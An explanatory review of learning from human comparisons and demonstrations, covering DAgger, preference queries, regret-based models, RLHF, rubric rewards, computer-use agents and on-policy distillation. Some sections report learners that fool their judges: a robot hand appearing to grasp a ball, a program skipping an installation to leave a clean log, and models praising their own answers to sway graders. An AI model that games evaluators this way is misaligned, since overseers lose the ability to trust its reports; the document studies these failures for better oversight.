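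The term Adv makes the regret bound smaller, and if Adv is large enough, the learner does better than the expert. Suppose a pilot always passes a certain tree on the left and can expect 8 points from there. Passing it on the right and then flying as usual would bring 9. In DAgger, the pilot labels the state "left", and the learner copies the habit. If the pilot instead compares the two turns by their Q-values, the pilot prefers "right", and the learner gains a point that the pilot misses. Adv is the sum of such gains over the states the learner visits. Earlier methods with a similar guarantee needed the expert's actions and the rewards as well.

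The method works only if experts judge actions better than they choose them. If a pilot just picks the turn they would have made, the learner gains nothing. People can sometimes see that a habit is a mistake, but the paper's proof assumes this ability and its experiments don't test it.

### Comparisons while the robot is in use

*Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) uses action comparisons after training, while the robot is doing its job. The robot first practises many versions of a task, such as driving for people who like different speeds and lanes. It can then drive for each kind of person, but it still has to identify which kind it is driving for. It gives each kind a probability, which it updates after every answer to a comparison.

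The robot asks a question only if the expected gain from the answer exceeds a threshold set by the engineer. For example, a self-driving car catches up with a slower one and considers its passenger equally likely to be impatient or cautious. For an impatient passenger, overtaking is worth 10 points and slowing down 4. For a cautious one, overtaking is worth 2 and slowing down 8. Without asking, either action is worth 6 on average. With a reliable answer, the car gets 10 or 8, an average of 9, so the question is worth 3 points.

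In a study with a driving simulator, 22 people compared actions such as "slower" and "shift right". The new method used about 8 questions on average, while a method that triggered a question whenever the car was uncertain used about 10, most of them repeats. Among participants who cared most about speed, the car's average speed differed from the one they wanted by about 8% with the new method and 15% with the other. Participants also thought that the new method's questions came at more important moments. They rated the car's driving higher with the new method too, but not by a statistically significant margin.

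Eight answers were enough because the car could already drive. Participants only had to supply a preference that they alone could know, not teach it a skill. Each action also had a simple name. Myers and colleagues expect comparisons to be harder when actions are continuous or involve many joints, and suggest showing people a simulation of both options. They also warn that their method assumes immediate answers, which people may not be able to give in city traffic.

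### How much can one answer tell the learner?

A question with two possible answers gives the learner at most one bit of information, and it gives a full bit only if the learner considered both answers equally likely. If the learner was already 88% sure of the answer, it gains about half a bit on average.

A steering wheel illustrates how many comparisons this can take. Suppose the wheel turns 1,080 degrees from end to end, and an angle gets steadily worse the further it is from the best one, at the same rate on both sides. The expert then always prefers whichever of two angles is closer to the best. Comparing 90 degrees left with 90 degrees right shows which side of the centre the best angle is on. If it is on the right, comparing 180 with 360 degrees right shows whether it is above or below 270. Each answer halves the range, so seven error-free answers narrow it to 1,080/2⁷, or about 8.4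 degrees.

A single label can be informative even if it is noisy. If the expert names an angle with a random error whose standard deviation is 15 degrees, and all angles were equally likely beforehand, the label provides about 4.1 bits of information, slightly more than four error-free comparisons. To match seven comparisons, the standard deviation would have to be about 2 degrees. Averaging about 54 independent labels with the 15-degree error would also match seven, if the expert has no habit of turning too far.

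Comparisons become unreliable too, especially towards the end of the search. By the seventh question, one of the two angles is on average only about 8 degrees closer to the best angle than the other. If 10 degrees correspond to one point in the Bradley-Terry model, the expert picks the closer angle about 69% of the time, so each answer provides only about a tenth of a bit of information.

The halving method also fails if errors on one side of the best angle are worse than errors on the other. Suppose the best angle is 20 degrees, and the expert compares 10 with 40. The 10-degree turn is closer but hits a tree, so the expert prefers 40. The learner then concludes that the best angle is above 25 degrees and discards the part of the range that contains 20.

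The backflip shows that a little information from people can be enough. With four possible replies to each question, 900 answers contain at most 1,800 bits, or 225 bytes, which is hardly enough to specify the position of every joint at every moment. The learner used the answers to work out which behaviour people wanted, and it learned how to move by practising in the simulator. An expert who names actions also has to supply much of the information about how to move.

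*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a comparison generally tells the learner less than a demonstration by the expert, but is useful when people find good demonstrations hard to give. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, the two are commonly combined, as in DemPref, by starting with demonstrations and refining with comparisons. The number of answers needed is still a problem. According to Zhu and colleagues, most robotics research on comparisons has a program answer in place of people because of the cost.

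### Learning without a separate reward model

Some newer methods skip the reward model and adjust the policy directly. The best known, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), appeared in 2023 for language models. A related method for robots, Contrastive Preference Learning, uses the policy's own probabilities as scores. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (Cho, Ju and colleagues, 2025) explains why this is possible. If the best policy keeps some randomness in its choices, the logarithm of the probability it gives an action shows how good that action is compared with the alternatives.

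In the simplest version, a segment's score is the sum of its actions' log probabilities. Suppose the policy gives the two actions in one segment probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and the two actions in another 0.5 and 0.1. The products are 0.2 and 0.05, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts that the expert prefers the first segment with probability 0.2/(0.2 + 0.05), or 80%. If the expert prefers the first segment, training makes its actions more likely relative to those in the other segment.

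Cho and colleagues object that this treats every segment as if the best policy had produced it. A drone may hit a branch because it turned badly or because a gust caught it, and a learner that ignores which policy was flying can confuse the two. Their method records which policy produced each segment. They tested it on six simulated robot tasks with four kinds of dataset, using a program to answer the comparisons. It had a higher average success rate than a method with a reward model in 14 of the 24 combinations, with about 6.3% as many parameters. Contrastive Preference Learning, which also has no reward model, beat the reward-model method in just one, so leaving out the reward model doesn't by itself improve the results.

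Xia and colleagues' method does not need pairs. Like EIL, it treats the robot's last actions before a takeover (here ten) as undesirable, and it treats the person's corrections as desirable. Training then makes desirable actions more likely and undesirable ones less likely. *PreferenceFlow* (2026) also learns from takeovers but leaves the robot's policy unchanged. It trains a separate model to compare short sequences of actions and uses it to steer the policy's choices while the robot is running.

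Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, learn a policy directly from segments that can start in different states. They assume that people judge what a segment shows plus a guess about what would happen next. If people can watch only N steps in total, the bound on the learner's error for segments of L steps is

√(L log(2/δ)/N) / (1 − γ) + γ^(L−1) × ν

Here γ is slightly below 1 and makes later rewards count less, ν is the largest error in people's guesses, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. Short segments depend heavily on the guess. Long ones show more of the outcome, but people can watch fewer of them. With γ = 0.99, lengthening segments from 5 to 50 steps reduces the error from guessing by about 36%, but roughly triples the error from having fewer segments. Comparing one-step segments is in effect comparing actions, and the guess then counts in full. In a simulated running task,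 the best segment length increased with the number of steps the evaluator could watch, as the bound predicts.

The experiments used 50 simulated answers for every pair to estimate how strongly the evaluator preferred one segment. If 44 of the 50 answers favour the first segment, the Bradley-Terry model implies a lead of about 2 points. For runs of 1,000 steps and segments of 50 steps, training requires about 4.5 million answers, which would take people 5,000 hours at four seconds each. Assmus and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits only cases where feedback is easy to obtain, and suggest that a program, another AI system or a learned preference model could provide some of it. A learned model would bring back some of the problems of reward models, but it could keep judging new attempts after people had stopped answering.

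## When do comparisons run into the same difficulty?

Comparisons are supposed to solve two problems: missing history, and skill that people can't put into words or numbers. Comparing two actions helps mainly with the second. Comparing two segments helps with both, but a computer then has to work out which action made the difference.

### A car heading for a wall

Suppose a photograph shows a car 20 metres from a brick wall, and an expert has to choose between braking in a straight line and swerving. The expert doesn't have to say how far to turn the wheel, but the photograph doesn't show how fast the car is going. If the brakes slow the car by 8 metres per second every second, it needs about 6 metres to stop from 10 metres per second and 25 metres to stop from 20. Braking is enough at the lower speed, but at the higher speed the car hits the wall. Neither answer is right at both speeds,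 so the missing speed limits the expert's accuracy in comparing actions, just as it does in naming one.

A speedometer reading would solve this, but the expert would still have to predict what each action leads to. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) calls action comparisons demanding because the expert has to know the expected long-term outcome. A swerve may avoid the wall, but someone then has to straighten the car. Swerving may be the better choice if a skilled driver will do that, but braking may be better if a half-trained learner will. Sekhari and colleagues assume that experts imagine themselves taking over. An expert who imagines the learner carrying on could reasonably give the opposite answer.

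Suppose the expert watches two clips instead. In the first, the car starts in a safe position, speeds towards the wall and is about to crash when the clip ends. In the second, the car starts on course for the wall but swerves and only scrapes it. The clips show how fast the car is going and what the swerve achieves, so the expert has much less to guess. Wirth and colleagues consider this the least demanding kind of comparison.

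The computer now has the harder job of working out which actions made one clip better. At ten actions a second, a two-second clip contains 20 actions, and the car may have braked, swerved and straightened. The expert's answer doesn't show which of these prevented a crash. Researchers call this the temporal credit assignment problem. It is especially hard when two clips start in different situations, because the expert may be responding to the situation and not to the driving. In this example, the car in the better clip is close to the wall most of the time, so a reward model trained on this pair alone could learn that driving close to walls is good. In 2017, Wirth and colleagues knew of no algorithm that could handle different starting states in practice.

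### What are people judging?

The pair of clips comes from Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), who use it in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* to question the usual assumption that people prefer the clip with more reward. If a scrape scores −1, a crash scores −4 and nothing else counts, the first clip totals 0 because it ends before the crash, while the second totals −1. The Bradley-Terry model then predicts that people will usually prefer the first clip, in which the car is about to crash.

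People may also count what they expect to happen after the clip ends, as *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) proposes. The first clip is then worth −4. This value depends on the person's beliefs, so someone who thinks the car can still stop would value the clip at 0.

Knox and colleagues suggest that people judge how good the decisions were. They measure this by regret, the amount by which a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour:

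regret = Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)]

V*(s) is the expected reward from state s under the best policy, and Q*(s, a) is the Q-value of action a under that policy. The first car's regret is 4 because it could have avoided any damage, while the second car's regret is 0 because it could not have done better than a scrape.

| What people judge | Value of driving at the wall | Value of the escape | Predicted share preferring the escape |
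|---|---|---|---|
| Reward during the clip | 0 | −1 | 27% |
| Reward during the clip and expected afterwards | −4 | −1 | 95% |
| Quality of the decisions (regret with a minus sign) | −4 | 0 | 98% |

To test this with people, Knox and colleagues taught workers on Mechanical Turk a game in which a delivery van moves around a grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and most moves cost a dollar or two. The workers then compared pairs of short drives. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 people.

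Each model's score was its average penalty per answer, calculated as in the training of a reward model, so lower is better. Guessing scores 0.69, the reward model 0.62 and the regret model 0.57. Very roughly, these scores correspond to giving people's actual answers probabilities of 50%, 54% and 57%. The regret model fits better but leaves a lot unexplained. Some of the remaining error comes from people who called two drives equally good, which neither model predicts.

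The choice of model mattered most when there were few answers. With sets of about 18 to 90 answers, the regret model led to near-perfect driving more often than the reward model. With about 180 or more, both always led to near-perfect driving. The researchers had added some pairs only to help the reward model, which had led to worse than random driving without them.

The van game was simple, and its players could see the whole map and knew what everything was worth. The regret model also assumes that people can recognise a good decision. Someone who doesn't know how to recover from a skid may not know which of two drivers made the better decisions, even if it is obvious which car ended up in the ditch.

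### When the computer assumes the wrong model

If people judge clips only by their reward, their comparisons can leave out information the learner needs. Suppose a driver can take a safe road worth 0 points or a short cut that is equally likely to gain 11 points or lose 10. The short cut is worth 0.5 points on average, so it is better. If the possible gain is only 9 points, the average is −0.5 and the safe road is better. But in both cases, people who always choose the higher total will rank the lucky short cut first, the safe road second and the unlucky short cut last, so the learner can't work out from their answers which road to take. People who judge the decision instead would prefer both short-cut clips to the safe road when the gain is 11, and the safe road to both when it is 9.

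Another problem arises in tasks that can end early. Adding 2 points to every step doesn't change the difference between two equally long clips, so the new scores fit people's answers just as well. But a van that loses 1 point per step should reach its destination quickly. With the added points, it gains 1 point per step and can score more by never arriving.

People may judge decisions while the computer treats their answers as judgements of reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, found that this does less harm than one might expect. With perfect learning, the best action in every state scores 0 and all others score below 0, so a learner that maximises its total score still behaves correctly.

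Real scores contain errors, however. If an error gives driving around the block 0.1 points, the van can collect points by circling forever. If every possible loop loses points, the van will end the task even when it should carry on. Treating the scores as rewards performed differently from simply choosing the highest-scoring action in each state in 75 of 1,080 simulated runs, and the scores of the loops correctly predicted which approach would do better in 73 of those 75. Including what happens after a task ends, which is always worth 0, brought the best scores closer to 0 but did not remove the problem.

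### Telling people what to judge

Engineers can also try to make people's answers fit the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with the van game. Showing people each drive's reward or regret moved their answers towards whichever number they saw. This isn't practical for real tasks, because if a computer could calculate these numbers, people's answers would be unnecessary.

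The researchers then trained people to calculate either reward or regret themselves, with ten people in each group. This worked well in the same game. In a new game with a spaceship, training in reward still affected people's answers, but training in regret did not. The researchers suspect that calculating regret had tired people out. Training in regret also had less room to improve the fit, because untrained people's answers already fitted the regret model better than the answers of the group trained in reward fitted the reward model.

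The easiest option was to change the question. The control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?" A group asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" gave answers slightly closer to the reward model. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no statistically significant effect on how well the answers fitted the regret model. Each of these groups had only nine people, so the study could easily have missed a small effect. In a version of the game with random tunnels, a question meant to draw attention to where the van ended up made people judge its decisions instead. Wording affects what people judge, but engineers can't yet predict how.

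### Judges who see only part of what happened

A clip can show the whole sequence of events and still leave out the important fact. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. People watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only between the camera and the ball, because from that angle it seemed to be holding the ball.

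In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) work out what a learner can learn from such mistakes. In one of their examples, a program has to install some software, and a person judges it by reading a log. The normal log is empty unless the installation fails, so an empty log could mean that the installation worked or that the program never tried. A detailed log also records success, but the person would rather not read it.

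Suppose a successful installation is worth 10 points, the detailed log takes 2 points off a success, and half of all attempts fail and are worth nothing. These are the average values:

| What the program does | True value | Value to a trusting judge, who thinks 90% of empty logs mean success | Value to a suspicious judge, who thinks 10% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips the installation | 0 | 9 | 1 |
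| Installs with the normal log | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs with the detailed log | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The trusting judge teaches the program to skip the installation, and the suspicious judge teaches it to produce an unnecessary log. In this example, no level of trust makes the normal installation look best, because skipping it guarantees an empty log. Simulations by Lang and colleagues produced the same two faults.

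The standard method failed in all four test cases. When the researchers gave the learning program an accurate description of the judge's beliefs, it found the best behaviour in three of them, although they attributed one of these successes to luck. In the fourth, judges with different goals would have given exactly the same answers, so even an unlimited number of comparisons could not have distinguished those goals.

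Lang and Forré propose modelling what the judge thinks happened. If people believed the robot hand had grasped the ball, a computer with that information could treat their approval as a reward for grasping. The proposal is still theoretical, and the hard part is finding out what people believe.

### Judges who disagree for reasons the computer can't see

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but isn't in the reward model's input. This includes history that only the expert saw and differences between people. For example, a passenger who is late for a train and one who feels carsick may give opposite answers about the same two drives.

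The main example is a chatbot for students applying to college. Most users have wealthy families and would rather not read about grants for low-income students. Suppose including this information makes a response 1 point worse for 80% of users and 20 points better for the rest. It improves the response by 3.2 points on average, but responses that include it lose four out of five comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Averaging numerical ratings would have shown the benefit, if people had rated the information accurately.

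Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the standard method ranks each option by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others, which is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. They also point out that people who understand this have a reason to misreport their preferences.

Their alternative is to estimate a range of scores for each option instead of a single score. Engineers can take a wide range as a sign that the answers may depend on information missing from the model. In the case of the two passengers, they could then ask who is in the car. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, similarly criticise current methods for often failing to model people's backgrounds and the situations in which they give feedback.

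### When both options are bad

An expert who compares can only choose from what the computer offers, while one who names an action can suggest something the learner has never tried. If both cars hit the wall, the learner finds out which crash was less bad, but not how to avoid one.

Such answers can still help if the learner can improve in small steps, as in Enduro, where people gave it credit for getting closer to other cars. They help much less when success depends on a manoeuvre that the learner rarely tries. Suppose only five of 100 possible manoeuvres avoid the wall. If the computer picks two at random, the pair has only about a 10% chance of including a good one. The rest of the time, both manoeuvres hit the wall, so even an expert who knows what to do cannot convey it by comparing them.

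Demonstrations can supply the missing options, which is another reason to start with them, as DemPref does. Kaufmann and colleagues add that later feedback can keep the learner from sticking too closely to what it was shown. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, treat each demonstration as the winner of a comparison with random behaviour, so every pair contains a good option. They tested six kinds of feedback on ten simulated tasks, three of which involved driving, and no kind was best in every task. Programs gave all the feedback, so the tests don't show which kind people would find easiest to give.

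### Asking better questions

The computer can also choose its pairs more carefully. Wirth and colleagues report that existing methods concentrate on behaviour close to the best found so far, which avoids many choices between two crashes. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues left out pairs with nearly equal scores, where a small error could reverse the answer. Their program had access to the true scores, but with real people the computer would have to estimate them.

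In the van experiments, people could answer "can't tell", and the researchers left those answers out of the training data. This keeps out some guesses, but if people choose "can't tell" mostly in difficult situations, the learner gets little guidance in the situations where it most needs help.

Showing more context helps with a different part of the problem. For the choice between braking and swerving, a short video would show the car's speed. Myers and colleagues suggest simulating both options, which would replace some of the guesswork. But longer clips make it harder to tell which steps led someone to prefer one clip. *Tell Me Why* addresses this by letting people mark the steps that mattered most to their choice, although its tests used a simulated person.

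Offering "can't tell" as an answer helps only when people realise they are missing something. The people watching the robot hand thought they had seen it grasp the ball, so they had no reason to choose that answer. A second camera angle might have shown them that it hadn't.

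## Does the difficulty arise when training language models?

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) treats the prompt and the response so far as the state, and the next token as the action. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, for example by running commands on a computer. For agents, *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the state as the whole history of actions and observations. An action is then a complete turn, which may include reasoning and a command.

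| | Drone | Plain text | Computer-use agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a labeller might see | One camera frame | The prompt and the response so far | One screenshot |
| Action | A turn of so many degrees | The next token | A click, some typing or a command |
| Demonstration | A flight | A complete answer | A recorded session |

Missing history is much less of a problem for plain text, because a person who reads half an answer sees everything the model has written. The text can still leave out what the user wanted. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) note in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that their labellers had to infer this from the prompt and might get it wrong.

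The complaint about intuition still applies. An editor may recognize a bad paragraph and write a better one without being able to state the rule the first one breaks. But editors are asked for whole answers rather than single tokens, so they can see and revise each sentence, and they never have to continue someone else's half-finished sentence.

### Written answers first, comparisons second

Training a language model on written answers is behavioural cloning, and the model can drift into text unlike anything in its examples. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that this training also doesn't distinguish between an important error, such as an invented fact, and an unimportant one, such as the choice between two synonyms.

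The researchers first trained models on summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. Paid labellers then compared pairs of summaries, and the researchers used nearly 65,000 of these comparisons to train a reward model, which they used to improve the models' summaries. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those the Reddit users had written 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large, trained only on written summaries, the figure was 43%.

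Among models with 6.7 billion parameters, longer summaries explained about a third of this advantage. The data also differed in quality, since the written summaries came from ordinary Reddit users and the comparisons from labellers whom Stiennon and colleagues had trained and supervised. The researchers could not afford to collect equally careful written summaries, so the experiment doesn't show that an hour of comparing is worth more than an hour of writing.

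Ouyang and colleagues extended the method to general instructions, with about 40 contractors. For the first stage, the contractors wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts. For the second, they ranked the models' answers to 33,000 prompts, four to nine answers at a time. Ranking nine answers produces 36 comparisons.

Each stage helped. People preferred the model trained on written answers to the original GPT-3, even when GPT-3 received a carefully chosen prompt with examples. About 73% of the time, they preferred the final model to the one trained only on written answers. The second stage again used more data, so we can't tell from the study how much of the gain came from comparing and how much from the extra work. The second stage also depended on the first, because most of the answers that people ranked came from models already trained on written answers.

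The contractors agreed on 72.6% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. If they all picked the better answer equally often and made their mistakes independently, each was right about 84% of the time. If they shared a bias, such as a preference for long answers, they were right less often.

### Experts write rules again

Researchers have since returned to asking experts to put their standards into words, now as rubrics. A rubric lists the criteria for a good answer and assigns points to each. A language model checks an answer against each criterion, and the reward is the total divided by the points available. For example, a rubric for a question about detecting carbon dioxide might give 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky and 3 for explaining why, and take off 4 for irrelevant detail. An answer that mentions that limewater turns milky without explaining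 why, and includes irrelevant detail, earns 5 of the 12 available points, a reward of 0.42.

This is easier than what engineers asked of specialists when they built expert systems, because each rubric covers a single question. But the expert still has to think of the criteria in advance. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes how models have learned to praise their own answers, which can fool the model that grades them. Few experts would think to forbid such self-praise before seeing it.

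Their method uses comparisons to find the missing criteria. During training, a language model looks at two answers to the same question, lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into new criteria. The researchers trained a small model with several kinds of reward and had other language models judge the results:

| Source of the reward | Win rate on general instructions | The same, adjusted for length | Win rate on expert science and mathematics questions |
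|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 30.0% | 28.2% | 31.9% |
| One overall score from a language model | 42.2% | 26.9% | 44.0% |
| Rubrics written by a language model | 39.5% | 28.2% | 46.4% |
| Rubrics written by people | 46.4% | 28.0% | 51.8% |
| The same, with criteria from comparisons | 54.0% | 31.5% | 61.0% |

Human rubrics did better than overall scores in every column. But after the adjustment for length, the model trained on human rubrics did no better on general instructions than the untrained one, so it may mainly have learned to write more. With criteria from comparisons added, a gain of about three points remained. When the language model drew new criteria from single answers instead, the unadjusted win rate on general instructions was 48.1%, so comparing two answers did seem to help.

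None of these rewards came from people's comparisons. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) likewise reports that rubrics beat overall ratings, but this does not show how rubrics compare with a reward model fitted to preferences. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Viswanathan and colleagues in which training on checklists worked better than training with such a reward model for following instructions.

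Yang and colleagues tested how well experts judge with rubrics and with comparisons. A language model wrote answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, and 51 practising lawyers either scored them with a rubric or compared them in pairs. The lawyers favoured the answer meant to be better in 66.9% of comparisons, while rubric scores put the two answers in the intended order only 54.2% of the time. A comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes and a rubric score took 4.7. Comparing saved time overall because three answers make three pairs, so each task required as many comparisons as scores.

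These figures seem to support the idea that lawyers recognise qualities they can't spell out, but they could have other explanations. The lawyers applied rubrics that other lawyers had written, so a poor rubric could account for the result. If unspoken expertise were the cause, the advantage of comparisons over rubrics should be largest among the most senior lawyers, but it was smallest in that group. The better answers were also usually longer. The researchers reversed this pattern in 300 further comparisons and estimated that about two thirds of the lawyers' success above chance was associated with length. If that share holds for the whole dataset, removing it would leave a success rate of about 56%, close to the figure for rubrics. However, length may have helped the rubric scores too, and a longer legal answer may be better because it covers more.

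Experienced lawyers did not agree closely either. In 66.2% of cases, a lawyer's choice matched that of the majority of the other lawyers who judged the same pair of quality levels, although they generally saw different versions of the answers.

### Screenshots bring the snapshot back

A computer-use agent works from screenshots, which can omit as much as a frame from a drone's camera. A screenshot may not show whether the agent has saved a file, what it has copied or which pages it has already searched.

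A screenshot can also reveal the correct action. A person moves the pointer to a button before clicking it, so a screenshot taken just before the click shows the pointer on the correct button. A learner could start clicking wherever the pointer already is, much as the car in the earlier example learned to brake when its brake light was on. *UI-Mate* (2026) deals with this by using a slightly earlier screenshot. If the screenshot shows the screen halfway through a change, the method uses a later one.

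Other conditions make computer use easy to demonstrate. A click on a named button is a discrete action, its exact timing seldom matters, and most people use computers every day. In *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (2025), two people recorded 312 sessions within a day, at about three minutes each. *OpenCUA* (2025) lets people leave their mistakes in the recording, so it also shows how they recover from them.

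The recordings show what people did but not why. UI-Mate has a model write the missing reasoning and a description of each action, while leaving the person's clicks and typing unchanged. The reasoning the model writes may not match what the person was thinking.

When people judge an agent's work, researchers usually give them more than one picture. Annotators in *Just Do It!?* (2025) could move back and forth through the whole session and read the agent's reasoning at each step. Those in *RealGUINoise* (2026) first had to do the task themselves. Both arrangements tell annotators what came before, and the second also makes them familiar with the situation.

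Labelling every step is a much larger job, and *ComputerSD* (2026) uses a stronger model to do it. The model labelled 34,188 steps from 1,776 sessions, marking about 60% of them incorrect. For each step, it received the task, the earlier context, the agent's action and the screen that followed, then described what the agent should have done and avoided. The screen that followed showed the result of the action, which a person labelling from a still picture has to predict. Researchers could easily check how well people label still pictures by asking them to relabel screenshots from their own sessions, as the people who taught the robot arm did with their videos.

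### A teacher that answers in any state

On-policy distillation also replaces the human labeller with a model. It trains one model, the student, on text that the student writes itself, with guidance from another model, the teacher. *Thinking Machines' On-Policy Distillation*, a guide from an AI company, describes a simple version:

1. The student writes an answer.
2. The teacher calculates how likely it would have been to write each of the student's tokens at that point.
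3. Each token receives a penalty, the logarithm of the student's probability minus the logarithm of the teacher's.
4. Training makes tokens with high penalties less likely.

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gave it 0.05, the penalty is log(0.5/0.05), or about 2.3. If both gave it 0.5, the penalty is 0.

This method scores every token, whereas reinforcement learning usually gives one score for a whole answer, so this method can need much less computation. Thinking Machines cites results from Qwen3's developers, who reached 74.4% on a mathematics test with this method, using 1,800 hours of processor time. Reinforcement learning from the same starting point reached 67.6% with 17,920 hours.

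The company names DAgger as an inspiration. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) shows that if the student learns to match all the teacher's probabilities, on text collected from the student over successive rounds, it is solving the same supervised learning problem as in DAgger, except that each label is a set of probabilities instead of one action. But in the simple version above, the teacher judges only the token that the student chose, and as Song and Zheng point out, making a bad token less likely doesn't identify a good replacement.

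Li and colleagues apply DAgger itself to software problems, including the variant that lets the teacher take some turns early in training. A student with 4 billion parameters trained this way solved 27.3% of the problems in a standard test, 3.9 percentage points more than with on-policy distillation. A student with 8 billion parameters solved 29.8%, a gain of 3.6 points.

A teacher model doesn't share the drone pilot's trouble with reaction times or joystick angles, and it receives the same text as the student. But it can still give poor answers in unfamiliar states. In *Meet Students Where They Are* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), teacher models finished mathematics solutions that student models had begun. One teacher solved 61% of the problems by itself, but only 29% when it continued from the first half of a student's attempt and 22% when it continued from the first nine tenths. Another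 teacher's accuracy fell less, from 47% to 37% in both cases.

The researchers did not test whether the teachers would also do worse after a long stretch of their own text. Zu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) partly checked this in *O²PD*. Their teacher also did worse as the student's part grew, but the student did better as the teacher's part grew, so length alone is unlikely to explain the decline. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) found a marked decline when the student's attempt had ended in a wrong answer.

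A model with enough room left can abandon a bad solution and start again, whereas a driver may be unable to rescue a skidding car. Much of the loss should therefore be avoidable, and Zhang and colleagues showed that it was. They trained the first teacher to finish students' attempts, rewarding it for correct final answers. Its success rate when continuing from the halfway point rose from 29% to 50%, although it became about 7 percentage points worse at solving problems alone. Its student's average score rose from 31.5% to 35.3%.

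A teacher model that can answer a question correctly may still label a student's mistake as correct when it follows naturally from earlier mistakes. In an example from Thinking Machines, the student is asked about ice cubes in a frying pan and does the arithmetic without accounting for melting. The teacher penalises the phrases that lead to the error but not the wrong final answer, because that answer follows from the text before it. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) warns that labels given after an error may reinforce the student's mistaken reasoning. In its experiments, the student's accuracy on new problems fell even as the student came to match the teacher more closely.

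Zu and colleagues avoid the least reliable labels by training only on the first fifth of each answer. Together with a different way of matching the probabilities, this raised average scores by up to 5.3 points over ordinary on-policy distillation.

### When the expert can't judge the answer

Stiennon and colleagues expected comparisons to be most useful where good demonstrations take great skill or a lot of time. This assumes that people can recognise good work they couldn't produce. Suppose two models each review a very large program for security flaws, and an engineer has to say which review is better. If the engineer couldn't have found the flaws and can't check the findings, the main argument for asking for a comparison fails.

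The engineer can still choose quickly, without a scale or a cut-off, and may agree with colleagues. Suppose engineers pick the more confident review 90% of the time, but confidence is unrelated to quality. Two engineers will agree on 82% of pairs (0.9² + 0.1²), more often than Ouyang and colleagues' contractors did, but each will be right only half the time. A reward model trained on their choices will learn to reward confidence.

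The damage would also be harder to notice. When Stiennon and colleagues trained a model too hard against an early reward model, its summaries got worse while their predicted quality kept rising. They found this out by having people compare summaries again, which works only if people can tell good summaries from bad ones.

Some tasks don't need a human judge. A program can check a numerical answer or run tests on code, and reinforcement learning can use the result as its reward. For other tasks, Stiennon and colleagues suggest training AI systems to help people evaluate the work. A rubric can also help if it divides the work into claims that an expert can check, although someone still has to know which claims matter. On-policy distillation doesn't solve the problem, because its teacher must already be good at the task.
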